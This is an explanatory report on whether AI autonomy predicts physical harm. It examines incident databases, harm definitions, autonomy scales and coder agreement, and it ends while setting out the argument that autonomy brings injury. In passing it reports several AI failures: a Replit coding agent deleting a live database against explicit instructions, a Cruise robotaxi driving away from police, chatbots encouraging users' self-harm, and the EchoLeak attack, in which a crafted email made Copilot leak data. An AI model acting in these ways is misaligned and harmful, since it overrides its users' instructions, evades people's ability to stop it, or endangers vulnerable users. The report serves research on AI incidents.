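# Does more autonomy in AI systems mean more physical harm? The evidence from incident records

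## The claim, the incident records and what counts as physical harm

An AI system's autonomy is the degree to which its actions take effect without a person approving them or being able to stop them. Software that drafts a prescription for a doctor to sign has little autonomy, while a car that steers itself through traffic has much more. Many people expect AI systems to injure and kill more people as their autonomy grows. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article on who may halt an AI system and on what grounds, says that harms become "increasingly physical and increasingly rapid" once systems carry out actions as well as supply information. Incident databases, crash reports and injury registers make it possible to test this expectation. The result depends heavily on exactly what people expect and which injuries are counted.

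In 2018 a self-driving Uber struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, attribute the death to the car's AI, because its model struggled to classify jaywalkers as pedestrians and so recognised the person late. Raine v. OpenAI, filed in a California court in August 2025, is one of a series of wrongful-death suits over ChatGPT. *The Law of Stop* cites these suits as evidence that purely informational output can do real harm. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe news reports of people, often teenagers, who died by suicide after confiding in chatbots, sometimes over thousands of messages, and lawsuits alleging that the chatbots lacked adequate safeguards.

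The same database can list both kinds of death as AI incidents. In Arizona, the machine's motion killed someone. In the chatbot cases, a person read text on a screen and later died, and the parties to the lawsuits dispute what part the text played.

### Four claims in one sentence

The sentence "autonomy predicts physical harm" can mean at least four things.

- The share claim: among recorded incidents, those that involve more autonomous systems more often include physical harm.
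- The rate claim: more autonomous systems cause more physical harm per unit of use, for instance per mile driven or per hour of operation.
- The causal claim: making the same system more autonomous in the same job raises the physical harm one should expect from it.
- The severity claim: when more autonomous systems do hurt people, they hurt them worse.

A share is the fraction of recorded incidents that involve physical harm. A rate is the number of physical harms divided by exposure, which is how much people use a system, measured in miles, hours or operations. One can rise while the other falls.

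| | Systems that need human approval | Systems that act alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of use | 10 million | 20 million |
| Recorded incidents | 400 | 100 |
| Incidents with physical harm | 40 | 40 |
| Share | 10% | 40% |
| Rate per million hours | 4 | 2 |

In these numbers, systems that act alone have half the injury rate of systems that need approval, but the share of their incidents that involve injury is four times as high, so the share claim is true and the rate claim is false. The systems that need approval have a lower share because they also produced 360 incidents in which nobody got hurt. If journalists lost interest in such incidents and only 40 of the 360 were recorded, the share for these systems would rise from 10% to 50%, above that of the autonomous systems, even though the number of injuries would be the same.

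Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw incident count mixes three things: how much people use the systems (E), how often use leads to harm (h), and how likely a harm is to be recorded (p). The count is roughly E × h × p. When a group's physical incidents are divided by all its incidents, E cancels because it appears in both counts. The resulting share depends on how often use leads to physical harm compared with other harm, and on how likely each is to be recorded. It therefore describes the kinds of harm the systems are involved in, but not the amount.

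Exposure affects how to interpret trends as well as comparisons. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the number of conversations about suicide or self-harm in which a chatbot encouraged a US user or failed to discourage them rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. All conversations on the subject rose faster, from about 4 million to 12 million, so the proportion with such responses fell from 60% to a third. The count alone would suggest that chatbots were becoming more dangerous, although the average conversation was, on this estimate, becoming safer. The estimate is uncertain because it applies OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to all other chatbots. It also measures bad replies rather than injuries, and the researchers' simulation gives only 58.6% weight to the interpretation that use grew while harm per use fell.

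Even a well-measured rate does not settle whether autonomy causes physical harm, because a confounder, a factor that influences both, can create or hide a link between them. The type of machine is an obvious candidate, since a car can crush someone whoever is steering it and a text generator cannot. The causal claim is that harm would rise if people kept less control over the same machine doing the same job. Anyone deciding whether to remove an approval step needs to know whether this is true. The rate claim could be enough for an insurer who only wants to know which clients will cost more.

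Expected harm depends on both how often injuries happen and how severe they are. A machine could injure half as many people as its supervised predecessor and still do more harm if most of its accidents were fatal. Evidence that autonomy makes injuries more severe is therefore not evidence that it makes them more frequent, or vice versa.

### Who compiles the records, and from what

Most of the available evidence on AI incidents across sectors comes from a few public collections, all of which rely on press reports or submissions from the public.

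The studies discussed below use the AI Incident Database (AIID), which the Responsible AI Collaborative maintains, more than any other. It defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated, so an allegation is enough. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors decide what goes in. Hoffmann and Frase counted more than 540 incidents in the database as of June 2023, and English-language articles made up over 99% of the reports. The latest figure, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, is 1,600. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, of which 123 named contributors had sent 4,932. Most of the contributors had happened to come across an article and passed it on.

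The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich economies, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The monitor takes clusters of news articles from a news intelligence platform and uses language models to sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly have led to an incident) and unrelated material. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in it, several times the size of the AIID. Duplicates explain part of the difference. The monitor groups articles within a rolling window of four days, so it can count a story that resurfaces after a week as a new incident. It also counts some general articles about trends as events. When the researchers searched it for US chatbot cases involving self-harm in 2025, they got 77 matches. After they removed duplicates and trend pieces, three cases remained.

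The AIID has a milder version of the same problem. One of its incidents can be a single death or a statistic about thousands of people. The same question had 12 matches in 2025, but an automated tally of the harms in those entries came to between 10,014 and 110,025, because a couple of them described whole populations of users or chatbot personas.

AIAAIC, short for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies, is a repository that also accepts submissions from the public. Its definition of an incident, quoted in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), covers sudden events that become public and cause or could cause harm. The word "automation" in its name suggests a broader scope than the AIID's. Hoffmann and Frase noted in 2023 that small non-profits and volunteer groups maintain the public AI incident databases, except for the OECD's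 monitor.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker is built on the AIID, so it isn't a separate fourth collection. It runs the AIID's reports through a language-model pipeline built by a company called Arcola AI and adds ratings for cause, type of risk and severity of harm. A finding that appears in both the AIID and the tracker therefore has one source. The OECD's monitor is more independent, though Mengesha and colleagues think it probably draws on substantially the same news as the AIID.

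The share of incidents that involve physical harm depends on what else a collection contains, because every incident counts in the denominator. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) uses the tracker's export of 10 June 2026, which held 1,498 incidents. The largest group, 567 incidents, concerned malicious actors, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that most incidents in that group are fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. The most common purpose of the AI systems in the whole dataset is making deepfake videos. Simon Mylius, who built the tracker's first classifier, told TIME that it is very difficult to see patterns in a database that puts autonomous vehicles and chatbots together without a structure.

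An event enters the incident record only if people notice, report and catalogue it. Mengesha and colleagues describe this selection as a funnel. The harm has to be detectable, someone has to recognise it as an AI failure, a record has to survive and reach a person willing to report it, and the report has to reach the database and fall within its scope. A fatal collision under investigation by a regulator passes through easily, but slow or diffuse harm mostly does not. If autonomous systems tend to cause one of these kinds of harm more than the other, the record itself will be skewed.

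### What counts as physical harm

This report defines physical harm as death, injury or damage to health. It counts property damage separately, although the most widely used coding scheme for AI incidents groups the two under one heading.

That scheme comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, where Hoffmann and Frase developed it. It divides harm into tangible and intangible. Tangible harm is material, so a third party can observe it and verify it afterwards. It includes injury and death, but also financial loss and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. Intangible harm includes discrimination, privacy violations and psychological suffering. A figure for tangible harm is therefore too broad to measure physical harm, which requires the narrower category of harm to physical health or safety. The two crashes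 of the Boeing 737 Max in 2018 and 2019 fall under more than one category, since they killed 346 people and destroyed two aircraft.

CSET uses a low threshold for physical harm. When its coders apply the scheme to the AIID, they count any injury, even scraped skin, as well as a shortened life. Hoffmann and Frase found that coders agreed most consistently about death and disagreed more about intangible harms, which is one reason to prefer physical harm as a study outcome. This report follows CSET in treating psychological distress as intangible, so distress alone does not count as physical harm. If it leads to self-injury or suicide, the injury or death counts.

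To count, the harm must also have happened. CSET distinguishes a harm event, in which harm definitely occurred, from a harm issue, in which it could reasonably have occurred. A near miss is a harm issue in which only luck or an unusual intervention prevented the harm. Hoffmann and Frase give the example of a self-driving car that fails to see a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. It is a harm event if the car hits a pedestrian, and a near miss if the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second. If the junction is empty, it is still a harm issue, though without imminent danger, because the same failure could hurt someone another day.

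The databases differ in how they treat potential harm. The AIID and AIAAIC accept near or potential harm as incidents. The OECD files potential harm separately as a hazard, and its *Name it to tame it* describes actual harm as a risk that has materialised. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident, as Sidhu and colleagues read it, rests mainly on harm that has occurred. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which catalogues failures of software agents, separates realised harm from demonstrated capability, so a working attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot with no documented victim does not count as harm. The choice of definition affects comparisons across levels of autonomy because some near misses are easier to document than others. A car's near miss leaves witnesses and often video, but a user who reads a chatbot's bad advice and decides not to follow it is likely to leave no evidence.

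Taxonomy coverage is also thin. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that 214 AIID incidents have codes from CSET's harm taxonomy, and Sidhu and colleagues state that nobody has applied any of the database's taxonomies to the whole of it. The definition of AI also affects which cases count. CSET's taxonomy for the AIID excludes rule-based algorithms and traditional automation. A strict reading could exclude some flight-control software, and with it some of the deadliest events in the record.

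### Direct harm, mediated harm and the causal test

Physical harm is direct when the machine's own motion or control injures someone, as in the Uber collision. It is mediated when a person acts on the system's output and someone is hurt as a result, as in the chatbot suicides, if the allegations are true.

CSET uses the phrase "directly linked" differently. For CSET, an AI harm requires an entity that suffers it, a harm event or issue, an AI system, and a clear chain of events from the system's behaviour to the harm. The AI need not be the only cause, but the harm must be one that would not have happened if the system had been absent or had behaved differently. Hoffmann and Frase contrast the Uber death with the 2017 crash of a driverless metro train into a wall in Delhi. The train had AI on board, but staff had failed to apply the brakes after a maintenance check, so the crash does not count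 as an AI harm. Mediated harm can be "directly linked" under this test. If a faulty diagnostic tool leads a hospital to treat a patient for a cancer the patient does not have, the chain is clear even though it passes through a doctor.

A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot is harder to classify. A news report can rarely establish whether the person would have lived without the chatbot. The AIID requires only an allegation, so it can include the case at once, while a coder following CSET has to make a judgement. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) makes the general point that direct and indirect impacts are harder to tell apart than they first appear, and that developers have little incentive to disclose the information that would help.

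### Severity scales

A yes-or-no code for physical harm gives a scraped knee and an airliner crash the same weight, so testing the claim about severity requires a scale. The existing scales are poorly suited to this. Under one older CSET scale on the AI Incident Database, harm is "critical" when many people died or almost died, but also when financial, property, social or political interests were seriously disrupted, or nearly were, nationally or globally. This category is of little use for studying physical harm because it mixes deaths with near-deaths and market crashes.

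The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* now rates incidents separately on 13 categories of harm. Ten are based on CSET's taxonomy, and three (psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse) were added later. Each category has five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. Negligible, rated 1, includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. A count of physical-harm incidents therefore has to start above 1, and the choice of threshold changes the share of incidents that count as physical harm.

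The export that Giudici and colleagues analysed covers the original ten categories and gives each incident three ratings per category. The direct rating records harm associated directly with the incident. The indirect rating covers secondary or mediated harm. The inferred rating adds harm that the incident information suggests. Observed ratings run from 0 to 5, and the researchers treat 0 as the absence of any positive rating. In their sample rows, a 2018 incident that hurt warehouse workers has a direct physical rating of 2, and another from that year, which lists airline passengers and crew as the harmed parties, has a 4.

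Giudici and colleagues also compute a score that rises as more of a category's incidents fall near the top of the severity scale. For direct ratings, physical harm ranks seventh of ten, with a score of 0.273 compared with 0.359 for malicious content. Physical harm ranks fourth on their main index, which measures how unevenly incidents are spread across the severity levels. The researchers caution that a high value on this index does not by itself show greater severity or prevalence, so the ranking does not prove that physical harm is among the worst AI harms. The analysis does not sort incidents by autonomy, so it neither supports nor weakens the severity claim.

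All these ratings come from a language model. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the original version of the system, which called the model twice. The first call summarised the reports and identified the harms. The second rated their severity from that structured list alone, because the commentary in news articles had been causing errors. Mylius's spot checks suggested that the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points on a five-point scale in around 20% of incidents.

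Human experts also disagree about how severe a harm is. In the pilot study behind MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten incidents on ten types of harm. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is conventionally labelled "fair". Several language models agreed with the experts' later consensus at least that well, but this is only partly reassuring because 0.31 is low. Agreement may be higher for physical harm, since Mylius saw more disagreement in qualitative categories than in quantitative ones, and deaths can be counted. The pilot can't confirm this, because the 0.31 pools all ten types of harm and ten incidents are too few to estimate agreement on a single type.

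### Why mediated harm changes the answer

If mediated harm counts, systems with no moving parts must be included. A chatbot can contribute to a suicide, an AI medical assistant can give a wrong dose that a patient then takes, and a navigation app can send a driver down a flooded road. Many people use some of these systems. Mengesha and colleagues cite a December 2025 survey in which 32% of US adults had used AI chatbots for health information, twice the proportion of a year earlier.

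Systems that only give advice mostly have low autonomy, at least over the act that does the damage, since a person swallows the pill or turns the wheel. If only direct harm counts, these systems can never count as causing physical harm, however many people die after following their advice. Part of the link between autonomy and physical harm is then true by definition.

The definition of physical harm can change whether the rate claim is true. In the invented example from earlier, suppose that 35 of the 40 physical harms among the systems that need human approval were mediated, and that all 40 among the systems that act alone were direct. If only direct harm counts, the first group's share drops from 10% to 1.25%, and its rate from 4 per million hours to 0.5. The autonomous systems stay at 40% and 2 per million hours, so the rate claim, which was false when both kinds of harm counted, is now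 true.

Including mediated harm adds cases with a weaker causal link, often one that is only alleged in a lawsuit. The number of these cases in the record also depends on who sues and which lawsuits reporters cover. A single total hides these problems, so direct and mediated harm need separate counts.

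## What autonomy means and how incident coders grade it

Testing whether autonomy predicts physical harm also requires a way to grade autonomy. Researchers have graded AI incidents on at least five scales, and a chatbot whose user self-harms can get the highest grade on one and the lowest on another.

A system's autonomy depends on whether people can approve, override or stop its acts. For example, if an infusion pump run by AI software suggests a dose and a nurse has to confirm it, the human is in the loop, because a person approves or carries out each act before it takes effect. If the pump changes the dose itself while the nurse watches and can override it, the human is on the loop. If it changes the dose at night and nobody reviews the change or could stop it, the human is out of the loop. The level of autonomy doesn't affect how much damage a given wrong dose does.

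### What autonomy gets confused with

A system's ability to do difficult tasks is a poor guide to its autonomy. A robot vacuum cleaner runs unattended with very little skill, while a language model that drafts complex contracts may need a lawyer's signature on every one. People confuse capability with autonomy partly because many definitions describe autonomy as an ability. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, which present the newer version of the CSET taxonomy, describe autonomy as an AI's capability to operate independently. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate AI agents, calls it the capacity to operate without external guidance. Taken literally, both definitions cover what a system could do if people let it, whereas an incident report describes what the system did. If someone approved every step, the system did not work alone, even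 if it was capable of doing so.

Authority is permission to act, and a system can act without it. In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a platform for writing software, reportedly deleted a live production database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. According to *The Agent Incident Registry*, the agent issued several consequential commands without anyone approving each one. It had the access needed to delete the database, but not permission. The deletion counts as autonomous because nobody checked the command before it took effect. A system can also have permission without autonomy, for example if a hospital authorises software to prescribe drugs but has a pharmacist check every prescription.

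Much oversight, such as audits and investigations, comes too late to affect the act being reviewed. A bank that reviews every automated transfer the next morning has oversight, but nobody could stop the transfers as they went through. Oversight can also lapse in a system that depends on it. A driver looking at a phone isn't supervising the car, even if the car's instructions require it. Coders have to decide whether such a lapse makes the car more autonomous, and their definitions lead to different answers.

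In a study of physical harm, the most damaging mistake is to confuse autonomy with the ability to move physical objects, which depends on the type of machine and not on who controls it. A scale that grades systems with bodies as more autonomous will link autonomy to injury even if removing the supervisor from a given machine makes no difference to the harm it causes.

The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, the older version of the taxonomy, has separate fields for autonomy, hardware, and what the AI was meant to do. In the last of these, "action" covers carrying out decisions by physical or digital means. Of 100 incidents, coders marked 66 as software only and 57 as involving action, so at least 23 involved AI that was meant to act but existed only as software.

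### Levels, and the trouble with a single ladder

Grading automation in levels comes from human-factors research, which studies how people work with machines. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out a ten-level scale. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 5 it carries out its own suggestion if the human approves, at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human.

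They also divided the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each to a different degree. For instance, software that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending automates most of the analysis but leaves the choice and the action to a judge.

The best-known scale of autonomy today is SAE J3016, a driving automation standard from the engineering body SAE International, which has six levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while a human driver constantly supervises. At Level 3 the system does all the driving under stated conditions, but a human has to take over on request. At Level 4 the system is still limited to stated conditions but doesn't need a human to take over. Level 5 removes the limits on where and when it can drive.

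SAE's levels describe sustained driving, so they leave out systems that intervene for a moment, such as automatic emergency braking. A car with emergency braking and no other automation is at Level 0, even though it can brake without the driver's input, often before the driver has noticed the danger. The driver controls almost everything else about the trip, but the automatic braking might itself cause a crash.

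The main objection to a single ladder is that it hides several dimensions. One system may do a very small job entirely alone, while another does a large job under constant supervision. Which of them is more autonomous depends on the dimension being compared. Lassiter and Bent treat autonomy as one of five dimensions of "agenticness", the degree to which a system has the characteristics of an agent. The others are interaction with the environment, learning, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time, and a system can score high on some of the five and low on others.

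Ladders are more practical for incident research, though, because they need only one grade per incident, and news reports often give too little detail to support even that. Coders using CSETv0 marked the level of autonomy as unclear in 10 of the 91 incidents with an entry in that field. If each incident needed four or five separate grades, many more would probably be unclear.

### Five scales for incidents

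The scales below differ in what coders grade as well as in the names of the levels.

| Scale | What coders grade | Most autonomous | In between | Least autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSETv0 | How the system functions | High: no human takes part in carrying out the action | Medium: the system generates a decision and a human oversees the resulting action | Low: the system supports a decision that a human makes and carries out |
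| CSETv1 | How the system operated at the time of the incident | Level 1: it operates independently with no simultaneous human oversight | Level 2: it acts by itself while a human actively observes and can override it in real time | Level 3: it suggests, and a human actively chooses to proceed |
| OECD levels, as coded by Allmendinger and colleagues | The act through which the harm occurred | Human out of the loop | Human on the loop, then human in the loop | Human support: a person acts and the system is a tool |
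| *The Law of Stop* | The system's degree of agency | Agentic: it acts over multiple steps with limited supervision | Assistive: it assists a human decision | Non-agentic: it is a tool |
| *The Agent Incident Registry* | The most independent action shown in the event | Fully autonomous | Semi-autonomous, then approval-gated copilot | Assistant |

CSETv1 numbers its levels in the opposite direction to SAE, so Level 1 is the most autonomous. A driver-assistance car at SAE Level 2 will usually also get Level 2 in CSETv1, but only by coincidence, since a robotaxi at SAE Level 4 gets Level 1. Coders using CSETv0 describe how independently of people a system works, while those using CSETv1 grade how it was operating when the incident happened, so the same product can get different grades in different incidents.

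*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compares 9,001 AI incidents with what companies told investors about AI risks. Autonomy is one of many fields in its codebook. The study uses the OECD's four levels of action autonomy, but the researchers wrote their own rules for choosing between them.

The coder, a language model, first identifies the act through which the harm occurred, then identifies who, if anyone, was between that act and the people it harmed. An organisation counts as being in the loop only if a person reviews each case. For example, the human is in the loop if an employee looks at each flagged account before suspending it, but out of the loop if the platform automatically suspends every account above some fraud score, even if staff chose the threshold. The coder must support each label with a quote from the record or its articles, and enters "unknown"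 if there is none.

The most important rule for physical harm is that the person harmed never counts as the human in the loop. The out-of-the-loop level also expressly includes output that reached and harmed its recipient without review. When a chatbot encourages a user to self-harm and the user does so, the user does not count as having reviewed the chatbot's output. Nobody else reviewed it, so the human is out of the loop.

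This rule makes sense because, without it, everyone who acted on bad advice would count as having approved their own injury, and almost all mediated harm would be graded as having a human in the loop. The human in the loop is supposed to be a safeguard, and a distressed teenager reading a chatbot's reply isn't one. But the rule also ignores how much choice the injured person had. An incident in which an adult asks a chatbot about a drug, thinks about the answer for a day and then chooses to take the drug gets the same grade as one in which a robotaxi hits a pedestrian, who made no choice about the car.

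*The Agent Incident Registry* deals with this by recording causal role separately from autonomy. Its coders note whether the agent acted, the AI was the target, a human acted on the AI's output, or the source only elicited a response. The chatbot user would be coded as a human acting on the AI's output, whatever autonomy grade the chatbot gets.

The registry's own autonomy labels depend heavily on who owns the task. A bot that monitored incoming text and published replies with no human check is labeled "fully autonomous". The Replit agent is "semi-autonomous" because it ran several commands without approval, but within a coding task that a user had delegated. The label "approval-gated copilot" applies only where a consequential action or a tool connection requires explicit confirmation.

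The registry gives its lowest autonomy label, "assistant", to EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot with no documented victim. Researchers showed that a crafted email could make Copilot leak data without the user clicking on the email. The label is "assistant" because the leak happened during a conversation the user had started and Copilot had no ongoing task of its own. But nobody approved the step that leaked the data, so if the attack had harmed someone, a coder following Allmendinger and colleagues would probably have classified the human as out of the loop.

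*The Law of Stop* grades AI systems, from lowest to highest, as non-agentic, assistive or agentic. Its author, the law professor Oren Perez, had two language models apply this scale to incidents in the AIID. In the final tags, 883 incidents were non-agentic, 210 assistive and 120 agentic. The lowest grade can include systems with less human control than the middle one, because an assistive system has a human decision-maker by definition, while a non-agentic tool may have none if its output goes straight to the people it affects.

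### Six cases

The table applies the published definitions to six typical cases. The schemes' own coders did not assign these grades. An asterisk marks a judgement call.

| Case | CSETv0 | CSETv1 | OECD levels, as coded by Allmendinger and colleagues | *The Law of Stop* | *The Agent Incident Registry* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A driver-assistance car crashes under a driver's supervision | Medium | Level 2* | On the loop* | Assistive or agentic* | Semi-autonomous* |
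| A robotaxi with no driver hits someone | High | Level 1 | Out of the loop | Agentic | Fully autonomous |
| A user self-harms after talking to a chatbot | High or low* | Level 1 or 3* | Out of the loop | Non-agentic or assistive* | Assistant* |
| Automatic emergency braking stops a car for no reason | High* | Level 1* | Out of the loop* | Non-agentic* | Semi-autonomous or fully autonomous* |
| A surgeon steers a robot that injures a patient | Low* | Level 3* | Human support | Non-agentic* | Outside its scope* |
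| A judge uses a risk score to decide on bail | Low | Level 3 | In the loop | Assistive | Outside its scope |

Robotaxis are the easiest case because nobody in the car can take over, and a collision usually happens too fast for remote staff to prevent. In 2022, a robotaxi run by the company Cruise drove away from a police officer who had pulled it over. *The Law of Stop* lists this among its very rare cases of a system that resisted being stopped.

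The risk score is nearly as simple, since a judge decides each case and the defendant bears the harm. A judge who follows every score without reading the file would probably still count as reviewing the case, even though the review has become a formality. *The Agent Incident Registry* leaves out such scores because it excludes non-generative systems that rank people or decide eligibility.

#### When the driver stops watching

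The supervised car seems a clear case of a human on the loop as long as the driver is paying attention. CSETv1 requires someone who actively observes the system, and Allmendinger and colleagues require a person who monitored it and could intervene. If the driver was reading a message, a coder can reasonably conclude that nobody was supervising and move the crash to the most autonomous level.

That decision can itself create a link between autonomy and harm in the data. An attentive driver who corrects the car's mistake often prevents the crash, which usually leaves no incident to record. Crashes with inattentive drivers do enter the record, and if coders grade these as fully autonomous, they count the failures of supervised cars as failures of unsupervised ones.

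The rule about the person harmed creates a second problem when that person is also the supervisor. In 2016 a Tesla using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, drove under a lorry and killed the driver who was supervising it. Under the rule, the person harmed never counts as the human *in* the loop. Read narrowly, this doesn't apply to someone *on* the loop, such as this driver. But the coder also has to ask who stood between the act and the people it harmed, and in this crash nobody else did. If the rule is read more broadly to exclude the driver too, the same mistake by the same car is coded as out of the loop when it kills the driver and on the loop when it kills a pedestrian.

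#### Brakes, surgical robots and chatbots

Emergency braking gets a high grade here because the case assumes that the car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there and is hit from behind. The driver may in principle be able to override the brakes, but has only about a second to do it. If the brakes instead fail to come on, there is no act to grade, and coders have to decide whether an omission can be autonomous. The definitions in the table are of little help with that decision.

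The surgeon's robot fits the OECD's "human support" exactly, because the surgeon performs the act and the robot is a tool. The CSET scales have no equivalent, because even their lowest levels assume that the system offers the human some suggestion or decision support. A robot that only copies the surgeon's hand movements offers neither, so "low" and "Level 3" are only the nearest fit. Such a robot may also contain no AI under CSET's definition, in which case it would not get a grade.

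Under CSETv0, a coder could grade the chatbot's autonomy as high or low. It is high if the chatbot's action is sending a message, because no human takes part in sending it, but low if the message is treated as advice that a person then acts on, because the chatbot is supporting a human decision.

CSETv1 has the same ambiguity, and the AI Incident Database adds to it by wording Level 1 in two ways. One version requires only that no human oversees the system at the same time, which fits the chatbot well. The other also rules out simultaneous human "interaction", which excludes the chatbot because users interact with it during a conversation.

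### How the choice of scale can reverse a finding

Under the rules of Allmendinger and colleagues, the chatbot case counts as human out of the loop, the highest level of autonomy. *The Agent Incident Registry* would most likely label the chatbot "assistant", its lowest level. An ordinary chatbot also seems to fall outside the description of agentic systems in *The Law of Stop*, because it answers messages and does not pursue a task over multiple steps.

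The counts in *The Law of Stop* support this reading. Perez looked at incidents that nobody stopped because the technology to stop them was missing. Among those with physical harm, 18 involved chatbots or other conversational systems. Of the 30 with agentic systems, 29 involved vehicles, robots or software agents, so at most one involved a conversational system. If he sorted systems by kind the same way for both counts, at least 17 of the 18 conversational systems were not agentic.

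An invented set of 200 incidents shows what this can do to a result.

| | Incidents | Incidents with physical harm |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis | 50 | 10 |
| Chatbots | 50 | 30 |
| Systems whose acts a person approves or carries out | 100 | 30 |

If coders follow Allmendinger and colleagues, they put the robotaxis and chatbots together in the most autonomous group. Of these 100 incidents, 40% involve physical harm, compared with 30% of the rest, so more autonomy goes with more physical harm. If coders count only the robotaxis as agentic, 20% of the agentic incidents involve physical harm, compared with 40% of the other 150. In the same set of incidents, more autonomy then goes with less physical harm.

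Real records could show the opposite pattern. The out-of-the-loop level includes every chatbot error and automatic decision that reached people unreviewed. Most of these injure no one, so they would lower the share of incidents involving physical harm in the most autonomous group.

The agentic category, by contrast, skews towards physical machines. *The Law of Stop* is about AI systems that "move from producing content to acting in the world", and it describes agentic systems in terms of acting. The action doesn't have to be physical. Of the 30 agentic incidents that nobody had the technology to stop, software agents account for 6, but vehicles and robots account for 23. The median incident in the data dates from 2024, so much of the record comes from a time when few people used software agents and the AI systems that acted for themselves were mostly physical machines.

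*The Law of Stop* reports physical-safety harms in 81 of the 120 agentic incidents, but this high share is hard to interpret. Lack of supervision could explain some of it, but some also follows from how the category is defined, because it excludes most systems that only produce text or speech and includes many machines that weigh a tonne or more.

### How far coders agree

If two people grade the same incident differently, a finding about autonomy may depend on who did the grading. Researchers usually measure agreement between graders with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means they agree no more than they would by chance and 1 means they agree perfectly.

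According to the AI Incident Database, two annotators independently classify every incident under the CSET taxonomies, colleagues review the annotations, and a random selection goes through a further quality check. This should catch careless mistakes, but the published results don't include how often the two annotators first chose different autonomy levels. A reader would need that figure to judge a case like the chatbot.

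Allmendinger and colleagues measured agreement between two of Anthropic's language models, a larger one that coded every incident and a smaller one that coded a tenth of them. Over three runs, kappa ranged from 0.66 to 0.92 for the type of risk, the party harmed, the layer at which the harm arose, and the companies that provided or deployed the system. Kappa between the larger model and a human coder was also 0.92 on 100 incidents. These results are good, but they don't cover labels for autonomy. Models from the same company may also make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated coders.

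*The Law of Stop* gives the most informative account of coder agreement, and the results are not encouraging. Perez had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex each classify incidents without access to the other's codes. They agreed in 80% of incidents on what stopped the system, if anything did (kappa 0.46), and in 60% on whether a stop would have been feasible (kappa 0.32). Perez gives no figure for the agency tag, which grades a system's autonomy, but he writes that the models agreed on it less often than on what stopped the system, so agreement must have been below 80%. He calls the tag the least reliable of his descriptive tags.

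Perez settled the disagreements over agentic systems and physical harm himself. That makes the tags more consistent, but the grade in contested cases is one person's judgement. He also re-examined 24 incidents on which the two models had agreed, chosen because they were hard, and changed the coding in five, so the two models can evidently make the same mistake.

Careful rules improved agreement between coders less than one might hope. Before the main study, Perez ran three pilots on the code for what stopped the system and added a rule wherever the coders disagreed. Kappa rose from 0.23 in the first pilot to 0.56 in the second and 0.77 in the third, which used new incidents, but fell to 0.46 in the full set. Part of the drop may be an artefact, since kappa tends to understate agreement when most incidents fall into one category, as they did here. Still, agreement on the agency tag was lower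 than on this repeatedly refined code.

The definition of autonomy includes whether anyone could have stopped the system, and the line between a human on the loop and one out of the loop depends on this too. The models also had trouble judging it. In 273 of the 972 incidents in which nobody stopped the system, they disagreed over whether a stop was available or would first have required new technology or legal authority. A typical example is an operator that could switch off its own system but that no one could compel to do so.

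*The Agent Incident Registry* reports no agreement statistics because its labels were not checked independently. One person assigned or settled the labels, and a second reviewed all 487 records with those labels in view, so agreement between them would be weak evidence that the labels are reliable. The registry flags 113 records, almost a quarter, as debatable on causal role, but it has no similar flag for autonomy.

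Such disagreement could make the link between autonomy and harm look weaker or stronger than it is. If coders misplace incidents at random, the groups become more alike and a real link looks weaker. But the mistakes may not be random. In both studies that used language models, the same model graded autonomy and coded harm from the same reports. A report about a death may say the machine had "gone rogue", while a report about a harmless glitch in the same machine may not. If such language affects the grade, deadly incidents will be graded as more autonomous than harmless ones even when people had the same control over the machine.

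## The argument that more autonomy brings more physical harm

Most arguments that autonomy leads to injuries start from cases where nobody checks the machine. Suppose the software in an infusion pump calculates a dose ten times too high. A nurse who has to confirm the dose may see that it is wrong and refuse it. If the pump changes the dose by itself, nobody has a chance to catch the same mistake before the patient receives the drug.

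### From failure to injury

The argument begins with the fact that AI systems fail. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that current general-purpose systems sometimes invent information, write faulty code and give bad advice. They judge that existing techniques make such failures less common, but that the failures are still too common for many high-stakes uses.

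A person who has to approve an action will catch some of these failures. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from 1980, when computers wrongly showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found that the alarm was false. A nurse who can see only the pump's proposed dose, and not the patient's chart, has no second source of information to compare and is much less likely to notice a mistake.

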